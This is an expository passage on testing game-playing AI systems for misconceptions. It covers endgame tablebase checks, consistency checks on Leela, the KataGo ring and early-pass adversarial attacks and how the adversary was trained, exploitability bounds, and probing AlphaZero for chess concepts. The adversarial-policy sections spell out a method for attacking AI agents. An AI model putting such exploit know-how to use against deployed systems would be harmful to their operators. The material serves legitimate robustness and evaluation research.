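| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

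Over all six endgames, the strong network's policy alone made a mistake in 0.23% of positions, and search reduced this to 0.0035%, or about one position in 29,000. A weak network from early in training made mistakes in 10% of positions without search and 0.83% with it, so even with search it was less accurate than the strong network without search.

These figures only weakly support the claim about zugzwang. Pawn against pawn, where the result often depends on whose turn it is, had the highest error rate before and after search, but the rate after search was only one position in about 11,000. With a single pawn on the board, the strong policy made five mistakes in 8,596 positions, and search corrected all five.

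In queen against rook, the policy went wrong in about 2% of the drawn positions, which made up only 3.4% of the total, and in about 0.15% of the won positions. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by the number of moves to checkmate, and found that the policy made more mistakes at distances that were rare in the tablebase. This fits the idea that a network learns rare situations poorly, but a position that is rare in a tablebase isn't necessarily rare in training games. The researchers left counting the training positions to future work.

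Individual positions show why testers should record the policy, the evaluation and the searched move separately:

- In one queen ending, the policy slightly preferred a move that only drew. The evaluation scored the winning move much higher (0.35 against 0.01), so the search chose correctly after a few simulations.
- In a pawn-against-rook ending, both the policy and the evaluation preferred a king move that threw away the win. The evaluation scored the resulting drawn position at 0.91. Search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.
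- In a pawn-against-pawn ending, the policy slightly preferred the winning pawn move, but the evaluation favoured a king move that drew. Search played the king move at 1,600 simulations and switched permanently to the pawn move only at 2,700.

In the pawn-against-pawn ending, the policy was right and search made the choice worse. A tester who looked only at the move after 1,600 simulations would have counted this as the same kind of failure as the pawn-against-rook error.

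In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the tests to five-piece positions and to Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search and a smaller network. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. The researchers matched the programs at an Elo rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating setting offered. Zhou and Riis report that public lists rated a slightly older Stockfish at 3555, so these figures probably overstate its errors at full strength. Leela's error rate on some of the same endgames was also several times higher than in the earlier test, presumably because its network was weaker.

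Sadmine and colleagues grouped the errors by whether White was attacking Black's last pawn. In endgames where White had a queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed and 57.5% of those it played correctly. These figures imply an error rate of about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was not.

This class is worth investigating because it is easy to describe and the error rate is five times higher inside it. The researchers are also concerned about the queen-and-bishop and queen-and-knight endings, where 40–50% of Stockfish's mistakes occurred when the pawn was under attack. But the pawn was under attack even more often in the positions that Stockfish played correctly, so there is no sign that attacked pawns caused mistakes in those endings.

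Mathematicians can also solve some Go endgames exactly by dividing them into independent local fights and solving each one. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 such puzzles, all of which White can win by half a point. Its strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As the researchers repeatedly doubled the search, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle KataGo began choosing a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one.

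Some of the mistakes have been attributed to long corridors of empty points, where several moves have similar values. The network often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the correct move. This comes close to a misconception, because the situation is clearly defined and the error is in a consistent direction. To confirm it, a tester would have to measure how often the preference appears and how confident the program is in it.

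Checking moves against exact answers can miss some faults. Haque and colleagues counted any move that kept a win as correct, so a program could move its pieces back and forth without delivering checkmate and still have a perfect record. Such play could turn the win into a draw, which a player can claim after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The researchers left for later the question of how often Leela would run into this limit. Endgame results are also little help in judging a rule like NeuroChess's preference for moving its queen to the center early, since a position with four pieces is very different from an opening.

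### Deeper search when nobody knows the answer

In chess openings and middlegames, the reference answer usually has to come from a much longer search. If V_n is the score after n visits and V_N is the score after many more, then:

V_n − V* = (V_n − V_N) + (V_N − V*)

A tester can measure only V_n − V_N, the change in score caused by the extra search. Suppose a position is a draw, and the program scores it at +0.80 after 400 visits and +0.75 after 40,000. The test would show an error of 0.05, but the real error at 400 visits is 0.80.

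The extra search works well when it reaches a position that the program evaluates correctly. If an opponent can trap a central queen in four moves, a search of that depth will probably find the loss, however the network scores the queen. In the four-piece chess endgames, 400 simulations reduced the strong policy's mistakes by 98.5%.

A program's own search is a poor reference when the network also misjudges the positions at the end of the search, or when the policy steers the search away from the right move. In one of the Go puzzles, KataGo had spent nearly all of its 25,600 visits on a losing move. A tester who used that search as the reference would have marked the only winning move as a mistake. The Nim program's four million simulations would likewise have supported its incorrect evaluation of a won position as lost.

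A different program provides a better check. For example, *Chess AI* found that Stockfish did better than Leela on the puzzle in which Leela missed a checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Stockfish uses a different search method and network, so it is less likely to make the same mistake. If the two programs disagree strongly, at least one of them is wrong, but they can both be wrong even when they agree.

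A tester can also estimate the deeper search's error, V_N − V*, by running the search on endgames with known answers. The error could be much larger in a crowded middlegame.

### Contradictions between related positions

Some mistakes can be found without knowing the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of chess positions that must have the same value and compared Leela's scores for them. If the two scores differ by d, at least one must be wrong by d/2 or more, because the true value is the same for both positions.

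They used four kinds of pairs:

- A position and its mirror image with the colours swapped.
- The positions before and after a forced move, when a player has only one legal move.
- The positions before and after the move that Leela recommends, since the best move should not change the expected result.
- A position without pawns or castling rights, and the same position rotated or reflected.

The table gives the share of tests in which Leela's scores, which range from −1 to +1, differed by more than each amount after a search of 400 positions.

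| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some mattered. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at zero, because White could now force checkmate.

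The rates for different checks are hard to compare. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues generated positions with four random pieces per side besides the kings, and recorded the largest difference among several versions of each position. The other checks used positions from real games and made only one comparison per position. Small differences after a recommended move are also expected, because a game becomes slightly less uncertain with every move.

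With eight times as much search, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest contradictions. With a search of 1,600 positions, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.08% to 0.2% of the positions generated in three runs of the algorithm, compared with 0.01% of random ones. Failures found this way show that a fault exists, but not how often it would come up in play.

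The tester can't tell from a contradiction alone which of the two scores is wrong. To find a misconception, the tester would still have to group the failures and check whether they share some feature, such as an exposed king, and whether the error usually goes in the same direction.

These checks can also miss a misconception if the program applies it consistently. Suppose a program adds 0.5 to the score of any player with a queen in the centre. Swapping the colours gives the other player the same bonus, so the scores agree. A forced or recommended move usually leaves the queen in place, and rotating the board keeps it in the centre. The program would pass almost every test even though it misjudges all these positions.

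## Finding misconceptions with an opponent trained to exploit them

An opponent can beat a program by steering play towards errors that consistency checks miss. In the best-known case, a human player found a weakness by chance.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. It was also in a good position in the fourth game until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

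Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted some of the program's numbers on Twitter, and WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes them. The value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and the estimate "dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore played on for eight moves after its mistake with a score of about +0.4 on the scale from −1 to +1. Hassabis first wrote that the program "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of this network.

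IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that the lead researcher, David Silver, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look into the failure. DeepMind later suggested that the right answer may have been too deep in the search tree for AlphaGo to reach, or that the value network's training set may have contained too few similar positions. The company did not settle on either explanation, but said that its latest version had fixed the problem.

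More search from the same position, and tests on similar ones, could have helped separate the two causes. If a new version handles this position correctly, that doesn't show which cause was responsible, and the new version may still fail in similar positions. Communications of the ACM later described AlphaGo's "delusions", persistent holes in its evaluation, which suggests the game was not an isolated accident. To identify the class of positions behind such an error, researchers need an opponent that can reach them repeatedly.

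### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, the adversary, against KataGo, the victim. They kept KataGo's network frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its search could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

Around the same time, Lan and colleagues instead altered positions directly, and found that adding two chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions. Wang and colleagues considered this unrealistic because the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move itself, and anyone who could dictate an opponent's moves could also make that opponent resign.

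Their training resembled AlphaZero's, with three changes:

1. The adversary played against KataGo, and its network trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. Training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
2. During search, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network.
3. The researchers began with a weak version of KataGo and made it stronger in stages.

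The second change lets the adversary find mistakes that an ordinary search would ignore. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy, because the opponent is the same program. The adversary instead draws each of KataGo's replies at random, using the probabilities in KataGo's policy. On its own turns, it explores the move c with the highest value of

Q(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

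Q(c) is the average score of the positions examined after c, and p(c) is the probability the adversary's policy gives to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, and n(c) is the number examined after c. The constant α controls how strongly the search favours moves it has explored less. The average and the counts leave out unfinished positions where it is KataGo's turn, which the adversary's network was not trained on.

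Suppose a move wins if KataGo blunders and loses if KataGo finds the right reply. A search that assumes the best reply would score the move at −1. If KataGo's policy gives the blunder a probability of 90%, the adversary's search would score the move at about 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so the adversary learns to play it.

This model is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Against KataGo with up to 128 visits, the final adversary did just as well with the simpler model.

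The third change was to train the adversary against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. The adversary's network began with random parameters, which the researchers hoped would encourage it to look for weaknesses and not just become a good Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong one and learns little from it, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo from its published training history. They switched to a later version each time the adversary won more than half of its games. After 11 networks, they increased KataGo's search in stages from one visit to 131,072, and at most of these stages the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

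| | Computing time (days on one V100 graphics processor) | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|
| First adversary, against KataGo without search | 20.4 | 0.13% |
| Second adversary, against KataGo with search | 2,223 | 14% |
| KataGo's strongest network | at least 15,881 | 100% |

The second adversary played about a million games in training, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training, but it used 14% as much computing time because KataGo searched many positions per move in the later stages. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing time, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

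An adversary could also win by becoming a better Go player than KataGo, which would reveal little about any particular error. The researchers therefore checked that theirs lost to weak players. A Go novice beat the second adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. That adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it was rated at about novice level.

### Passing too early

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones over the rest, most of which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the rules in use, a player gets no points for an empty area that contains enemy stones. KataGo therefore got no points for most of its territory, and the adversary won with its corner.

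In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo's pass was a mistake in the game it was trained to play, even though human players would agree that the scattered stones were lost, remove them and give KataGo the win. KataGo receives the rules as an input to its network, and it had trained on variants of these rules. The researchers had also switched off its optional features for playing in a more human way.

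Even simple programs could exploit the weakness. One that made random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. An earlier KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a program that chose its moves completely at random. But when the strongest network searched with 32 or more visits, it no longer lost to the trained adversary.

When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, which confirmed that the passes had caused its earlier wins. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program that found a different weakness.

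### Capturing a ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Large groups usually have many liberties, or room to make more, but an opponent can still surround and capture them.

The new adversary first places a small group that seems unable to survive. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, attacking it from inside and outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and often plays elsewhere. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

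In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group around move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found a way to save it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning can stay high for many moves after the ring is beyond rescue.

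These are the results for the final version of the adversary, which examined 600 positions per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched program. Without the patch, KataGo did slightly worse at 4,096 visits, losing 97.3% of its games. The last figure in the table has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers estimated that KataGo surpasses the best human players at a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

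More search helped KataGo, but the adversary could partly offset this by setting deeper traps. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits, the team's expert identified the last position it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Those games were against an older adversary that had trained only against KataGo using up to 256 visits. When the final adversary beat KataGo using ten million visits per move, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the danger.

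The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search a billion positions from each. It chose a losing move every time. These were hard cases because they came only from games in which the trap had worked, but the result shows that a modest shortage of search can't fully explain the mistakes.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong Go programs. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally expect to win no games. The adversary still predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's network during these games, so its predictions were often wrong.

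A person could adapt better than the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied its games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they examined 100,000 positions per move. According to Engadget, he said the method was "not completely trivial" to learn but "not super-difficult."

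Pelrine then gave the KataGo bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's wall around the ring had several gaps, and KataGo could easily have saved its stones or captured some of his.

Pelrine's wins help to identify the misconception, because he needed only the general plan of making KataGo build a ring and then surrounding the ring. A person could hardly have copied the adversary if it had relied on an exact sequence of moves or a subtle pattern of stones. Other players have since used the same plan to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

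In ordinary play, even the best human players need a head start against KataGo. In July 2026, it played Shin Jin-seo, whom Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) calls the world's strongest professional. Shin received two extra stones, worth about 18 points, and more thinking time. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July. In the second game, he followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves, later cut a large white group in two, and held on to a shrinking lead. Korea JoongAng Daily describes ordinary strong play and does not mention a ring.

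The leading professional took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while an amateur had been able to give an earlier version nine stones. KataGo had kept training in the years between, including on ring positions. But the version that lost to Pelrine was already far stronger than he was at ordinary Go, and it still misjudged rings badly.

### Possible causes

Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal games, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily after KataGo's developer, David Wu, started about 0.08% of training games from ring positions, which supports this explanation.

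The passing error supports the same conclusion. Just before the end of those games, KataGo's predictions of the final score were typically off by about 223 points, while the adversary's were off by less than two. The adversary's network was of the same general kind and much smaller, but it had trained on many such positions, so KataGo's network could presumably have learned to score them too.

Wu has suggested a mechanism that would make the scores too high. It could explain why KataGo was so confident and why it erred in the same direction each time, which rarity does not explain. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points of the board. Information about a liberty could travel all the way around a ring and return to where it started. If the network can't distinguish this liberty from a new one, it may count it again and rate a ring with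 few liberties as very safe.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This left the best moves and the liberties unchanged and affected the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the closed shape itself affects KataGo's evaluation.

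They also compared the network's internal activity for a ring and a broken ring. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly between the two. Each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The same channels had changed most in a version of KataGo that had trained on rings. The researchers warned that the error might begin in an earlier layer and only show up in layer 26.

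None of this shows that KataGo counts liberties twice. A more direct test would remove liberties one at a time from a ring and from a broken ring with the same liberties, and check whether KataGo's evaluation falls later for the ring.

There is also some evidence that the neighbour-to-neighbour design of KataGo's network is not the full explanation. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program built on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. This program was also vulnerable to the ring attack, though a transformer might make a similar counting error in another way.

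Idealised forms of self-play would have removed the weakness, because they provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training did not reach such a strategy. The result was a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

Training may have removed some habits that protected KataGo. Partway through the adversary's training, before it settled on rings, it won by capturing other large groups that were short of liberties. A very early version of KataGo resisted this attack better than later versions. The team's expert thought that the early version was not responding to the danger but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group. Stronger players avoid such moves because they waste points. The expert based this explanation on a small sample of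 games, and the researchers did not test it.

### Measuring how exploitable a program is

Game theorists have a general measure of how much an ideal opponent could gain from a player's weaknesses. They call the strategy that does best against a given player a best response, and define the player's exploitability as

exploitability(π) = max over b of u(b, π) − v

Here π is the player's strategy, u(b, π) is opponent b's average result against it, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

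For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an opponent who chooses at random averages 0, so the games reveal no weakness. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Always choosing paper is the best response, and v is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

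Computers can calculate a best response exactly for some small games, but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Any opponent that researchers find still gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response must do at least as well. The ring adversary won 72% and lost 28% of its games against KataGo with ten million visits, an average score of +0.44. If it played Black and White equally often, v would be 0 and KataGo's exploitability at that level of search would be at least about 0.44, out of a maximum of 1.

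Researchers have used this approach in several games. Wang and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Lisý and Bowling used search to set lower bounds on how exploitable poker programs were. Their method relied on poker-specific rules of thumb, so it could not be applied directly to Go.

Timbers and colleagues developed a more general method, approximate best response, at about the same time as the work on KataGo. It also trains an adversary whose search uses the victim's policy, and it increases the victim's search in stages. They tested it on a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. Their adversary won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, which implies lower bounds of about 0.8 and 0.3 under the same assumptions. It is unclear whether that copy was stronger than the best humans. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in three ways, with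 results ranging from about the top 300 players in the world to slightly above the best.

High exploitability does not by itself reveal a misconception. A perfect Go player might beat KataGo in nearly every game by exploiting many small inaccuracies that form no recognisable class. This cannot explain the ring attack, because the adversary loses to novices. Nobody could identify the error from the win rate alone, so someone also had to study the adversary's games to see that they had rings in common.

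### When the adversary finds nothing

A failed attack shows only that one adversary, with a certain amount of training, did not find a way to win, so it does not prove that the program is safe.

The ring adversary trained for 545 million steps, and it struggled against KataGo with 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million. If the researchers had stopped at 450 million, they might have concluded that a moderate amount of search was enough to protect KataGo.

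The adversary's starting parameters also affect which weakness it finds. When the researchers started it from the parameters of an early KataGo network instead of random ones, it learned to set up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. KataGo should have passed, but a rule the researchers had added against early passing forced it to move. A single run tends to exploit the first weakness it finds, so it may miss others.

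Results against a retrained program are just as easy to misread, because a program that beats the original adversary may still lose to it after the adversary trains further. After KataGo had trained on ring positions for about five months, the original adversary won none of 400 games against one of the new networks with search, so its true win rate was probably below about 1%. After another 1,155 days of processor time in training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, though it built them slightly differently.

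In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) repeated the process with a KataGo network from May 2024. By then, KataGo's developer had also added positions from the researchers' newer attacks to its training. Another adversary they trained made KataGo build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against KataGo with 65,536 visits.

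## Looking for concepts inside the network

Researchers can't tell from an adversary's wins what a program's network has failed to learn. KataGo's network might miscount the liberties of a ring, or it might count them correctly but give the count too little weight. Either fault could lead to the same losing moves. To distinguish such faults, researchers study the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces when the network evaluates a position.

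### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. The concept could be whether a player is in check, for example. To build a probe, researchers:

1. run the network on many positions and record the activations h of one layer;
2. label each position with the concept, such as 1 for "in check" and 0 for "not in check";
3. find weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to the labels, without changing the network;
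4. test the probe on positions that they did not use in step 3.

To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe can output "yes" when w·h + b is above zero. Because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum and adds a constant, the layers before it must already have done most of the computation needed to detect the concept.

A probe can detect some concepts even in a network that has learned nothing about chess, because they can be read directly from the input. AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a set of 8×8 grids, including one for each type of piece, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. To detect a queen in the centre, a probe on this input needs only a weight of 1 on each of the four central squares of the queen grid and b = −0.5. The sum is at least +0.5 if a queen is there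 and −0.5 if not, so the probe is always right.

An attack on the queen is harder to detect. A black knight on f6 attacks d5 but not d4, and a black knight on c6 attacks d4 but not d5. Suppose these are the only possible squares for a white queen and a black knight:

| Queen | Knight | Attacked? | Probe's sum on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| d5 | f6 | yes | w(d5) + w(f6) + b |
| d4 | c6 | yes | w(d4) + w(c6) + b |
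| d5 | c6 | no | w(d5) + w(c6) + b |
| d4 | f6 | no | w(d4) + w(f6) + b |

To get all four cases right, the probe must produce positive sums in the top two rows and negative sums in the bottom two. But the top two sums add up to the same total as the bottom two, so no choice of weights works. The probe can get at most three of the four right. If a probe on a later layer gets all four right, the layers before it must have combined the positions of the queen and the knight.

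Even that would not prove that the network learned the combination in training, because a network with random weights also mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, some of which may happen to be useful. Researchers therefore also train a probe on the same network as it was before training. If the probe scores much higher on the trained network than on either the input or the untrained network, training has made the concept easier to read.

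### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used this method to track what AlphaZero learned about chess over a million training steps. Their concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. A program calculated the labels, so nobody had to judge the positions by hand.

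The positions came from 100,000 human games. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint (a saved version of the network), using up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on other positions. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect prediction scored 1. For numerical concepts, they used r², the share of the variation that the probe explains.

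Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive checkpoints before he saw the other results. The table combines his comments with the findings on concepts, including some from a longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021).

| Training steps | Concepts | Kramnik's view of the play |
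|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help predict AlphaZero's evaluation | – |
| 16,000 | Probes begin to predict Stockfish's total score | Crude judgement of material |
| 32,000 | Many concepts quickly become readable; king safety, threats and mobility matter more for the evaluation | Solid on material, but misjudges attacks |
| 64,000 | From layer 10 onwards, probes explain over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score | Better on king safety |
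| 128,000 | The probes' accuracy on the total score levels off; piece values approach the conventional ones | Much better at telling which attacks will work |

For many concepts, the probes scored poorly on both the input and the untrained network, so their later rise in accuracy came from training. Accuracy typically increased over the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results. But the probes could read the number of pieces each player had at every layer and checkpoint, and also from the input, as with the central queen in the example.

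A network can contain information without using it. To see which concepts went along with AlphaZero's evaluation v, the researchers predicted v from the concepts' values c:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. The weights w show how much each concept contributes to the prediction, and the table's entries on evaluation and piece values come from these weights. The concept "imbalance", which scores the combination of pieces each side has, could be read from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. Its weight stayed close to zero, which suggests that it contributed little directly to the evaluation.

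Neither method can show that a concept causes a move. A probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies the concept. Changing the position to find out is also difficult, because concepts are linked. If a player can capture a queen that is pinned to its king, a tester who moved the queen to safety would remove the threat to the queen but also leave the king in check.

Researchers have since tried similar methods on other programs. Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They examined both whether the program represented concepts and how it used them. Pálsson and Björnsson probed the neural network of a newer version of Stockfish.

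### From a probe to a misconception

Probing could point to a misconception if the network lacks a concept it needs, gives a concept the wrong weight, or represents a concept correctly in most positions but not in a certain class of them.

NeuroChess may have lacked a concept of the queen's safety, for example. In AlphaZero, probes did badly on several concepts involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. For a few concepts they did no better than chance at any point in training. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, the probes themselves may be to blame. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so the researchers added a penalty that made each probe rely on only a few of them:

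mean squared error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

A larger λ means a stronger penalty, which limits the probe to fewer activations. If information about pawns is spread over many squares, a probe limited to a few activations will miss much of it, so a low score doesn't prove that the concept is missing. Even if the concept is missing, the program doesn't necessarily have a misconception.

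The early checkpoints are a better example of a concept with the wrong weight. After 16,000 training steps, AlphaZero's network had access to the number of pieces on each side, and material already helped to predict its evaluation. But Kramnik found that this version misjudged material in complex positions and made bad exchanges. It lost all 100 games against the version from 32,000 steps. The later version had also improved in other ways, though, and the researchers did not compare the early version's evaluations with a reference answer. Because the early version was unfinished, the result is also weak evidence about errors that survive training.

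Researchers can test the weight of a concept more directly by strengthening it inside the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero on puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as making use of a vacant square. Each theme had 100 positions with known solutions. They found a vector v for each theme, meaning a direction in the activations that went along with it, and replaced the activations h with

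(1 − α)·h + α·β·(‖h‖/‖v‖)·v

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and α and β control the size of the change. The change could increase the share of puzzles that the policy solved without search. It helped most with the vectors that had been most accurate on held-out positions.

This suggests that the network represented the themes but gave them too little weight in some of the puzzles. However, the puzzles were chosen because the theme leads to the solution, so the same change could make the program play worse in ordinary positions. The puzzle results are therefore not enough to show that the program underrates these themes in general.

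McGrath and colleagues also found a class of positions in which a probe failed. They looked at the 0.05% of test positions, about 15 out of 30,000, where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

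The researchers think that AlphaZero and Stockfish divide the work differently when players are exchanging queens. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its evaluation function does not need to foresee that White will take the queen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. If this is right, AlphaZero's network was taking account of a capture that Stockfish's evaluation function left to search. The probe's error therefore does not show that AlphaZero misjudged the position, because the label was not a correct verdict on it.

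None of these findings demonstrates a misconception in the fully trained AlphaZero. To show one, a tester would have to connect a failed probe to wrong evaluations. KataGo's trouble with rings would be a good test case, because anyone can count a group's liberties exactly. A tester could train a probe to predict how many liberties ordinary groups have and then apply it to rings. If the probe overcounted the liberties of rings in the same positions that KataGo overvalued, the network would probably be miscounting. If the probe's count was right, the fault would more likely lie in how later layers used it. The tester would also have to check that the probe worked on other groups of the same size, since rings are unusually large.

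### Sound ideas that look like mistakes

A program can also learn an unfamiliar concept that people mistake for an error. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts without deciding in advance what they would be.

They started from AlphaZero's search. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

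v·h(preferred) ≥ v·h(rejected)

at every step along the lines. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that fitted, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, to leave out irrelevant information.

This produced many vectors, most of which were of no use. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
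- They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose the full program's move more often in new examples. The earlier version had to agree with the full program less than 20% of the time beforehand. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- They compared each vector with the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

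Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any names or explanations of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
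| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong.

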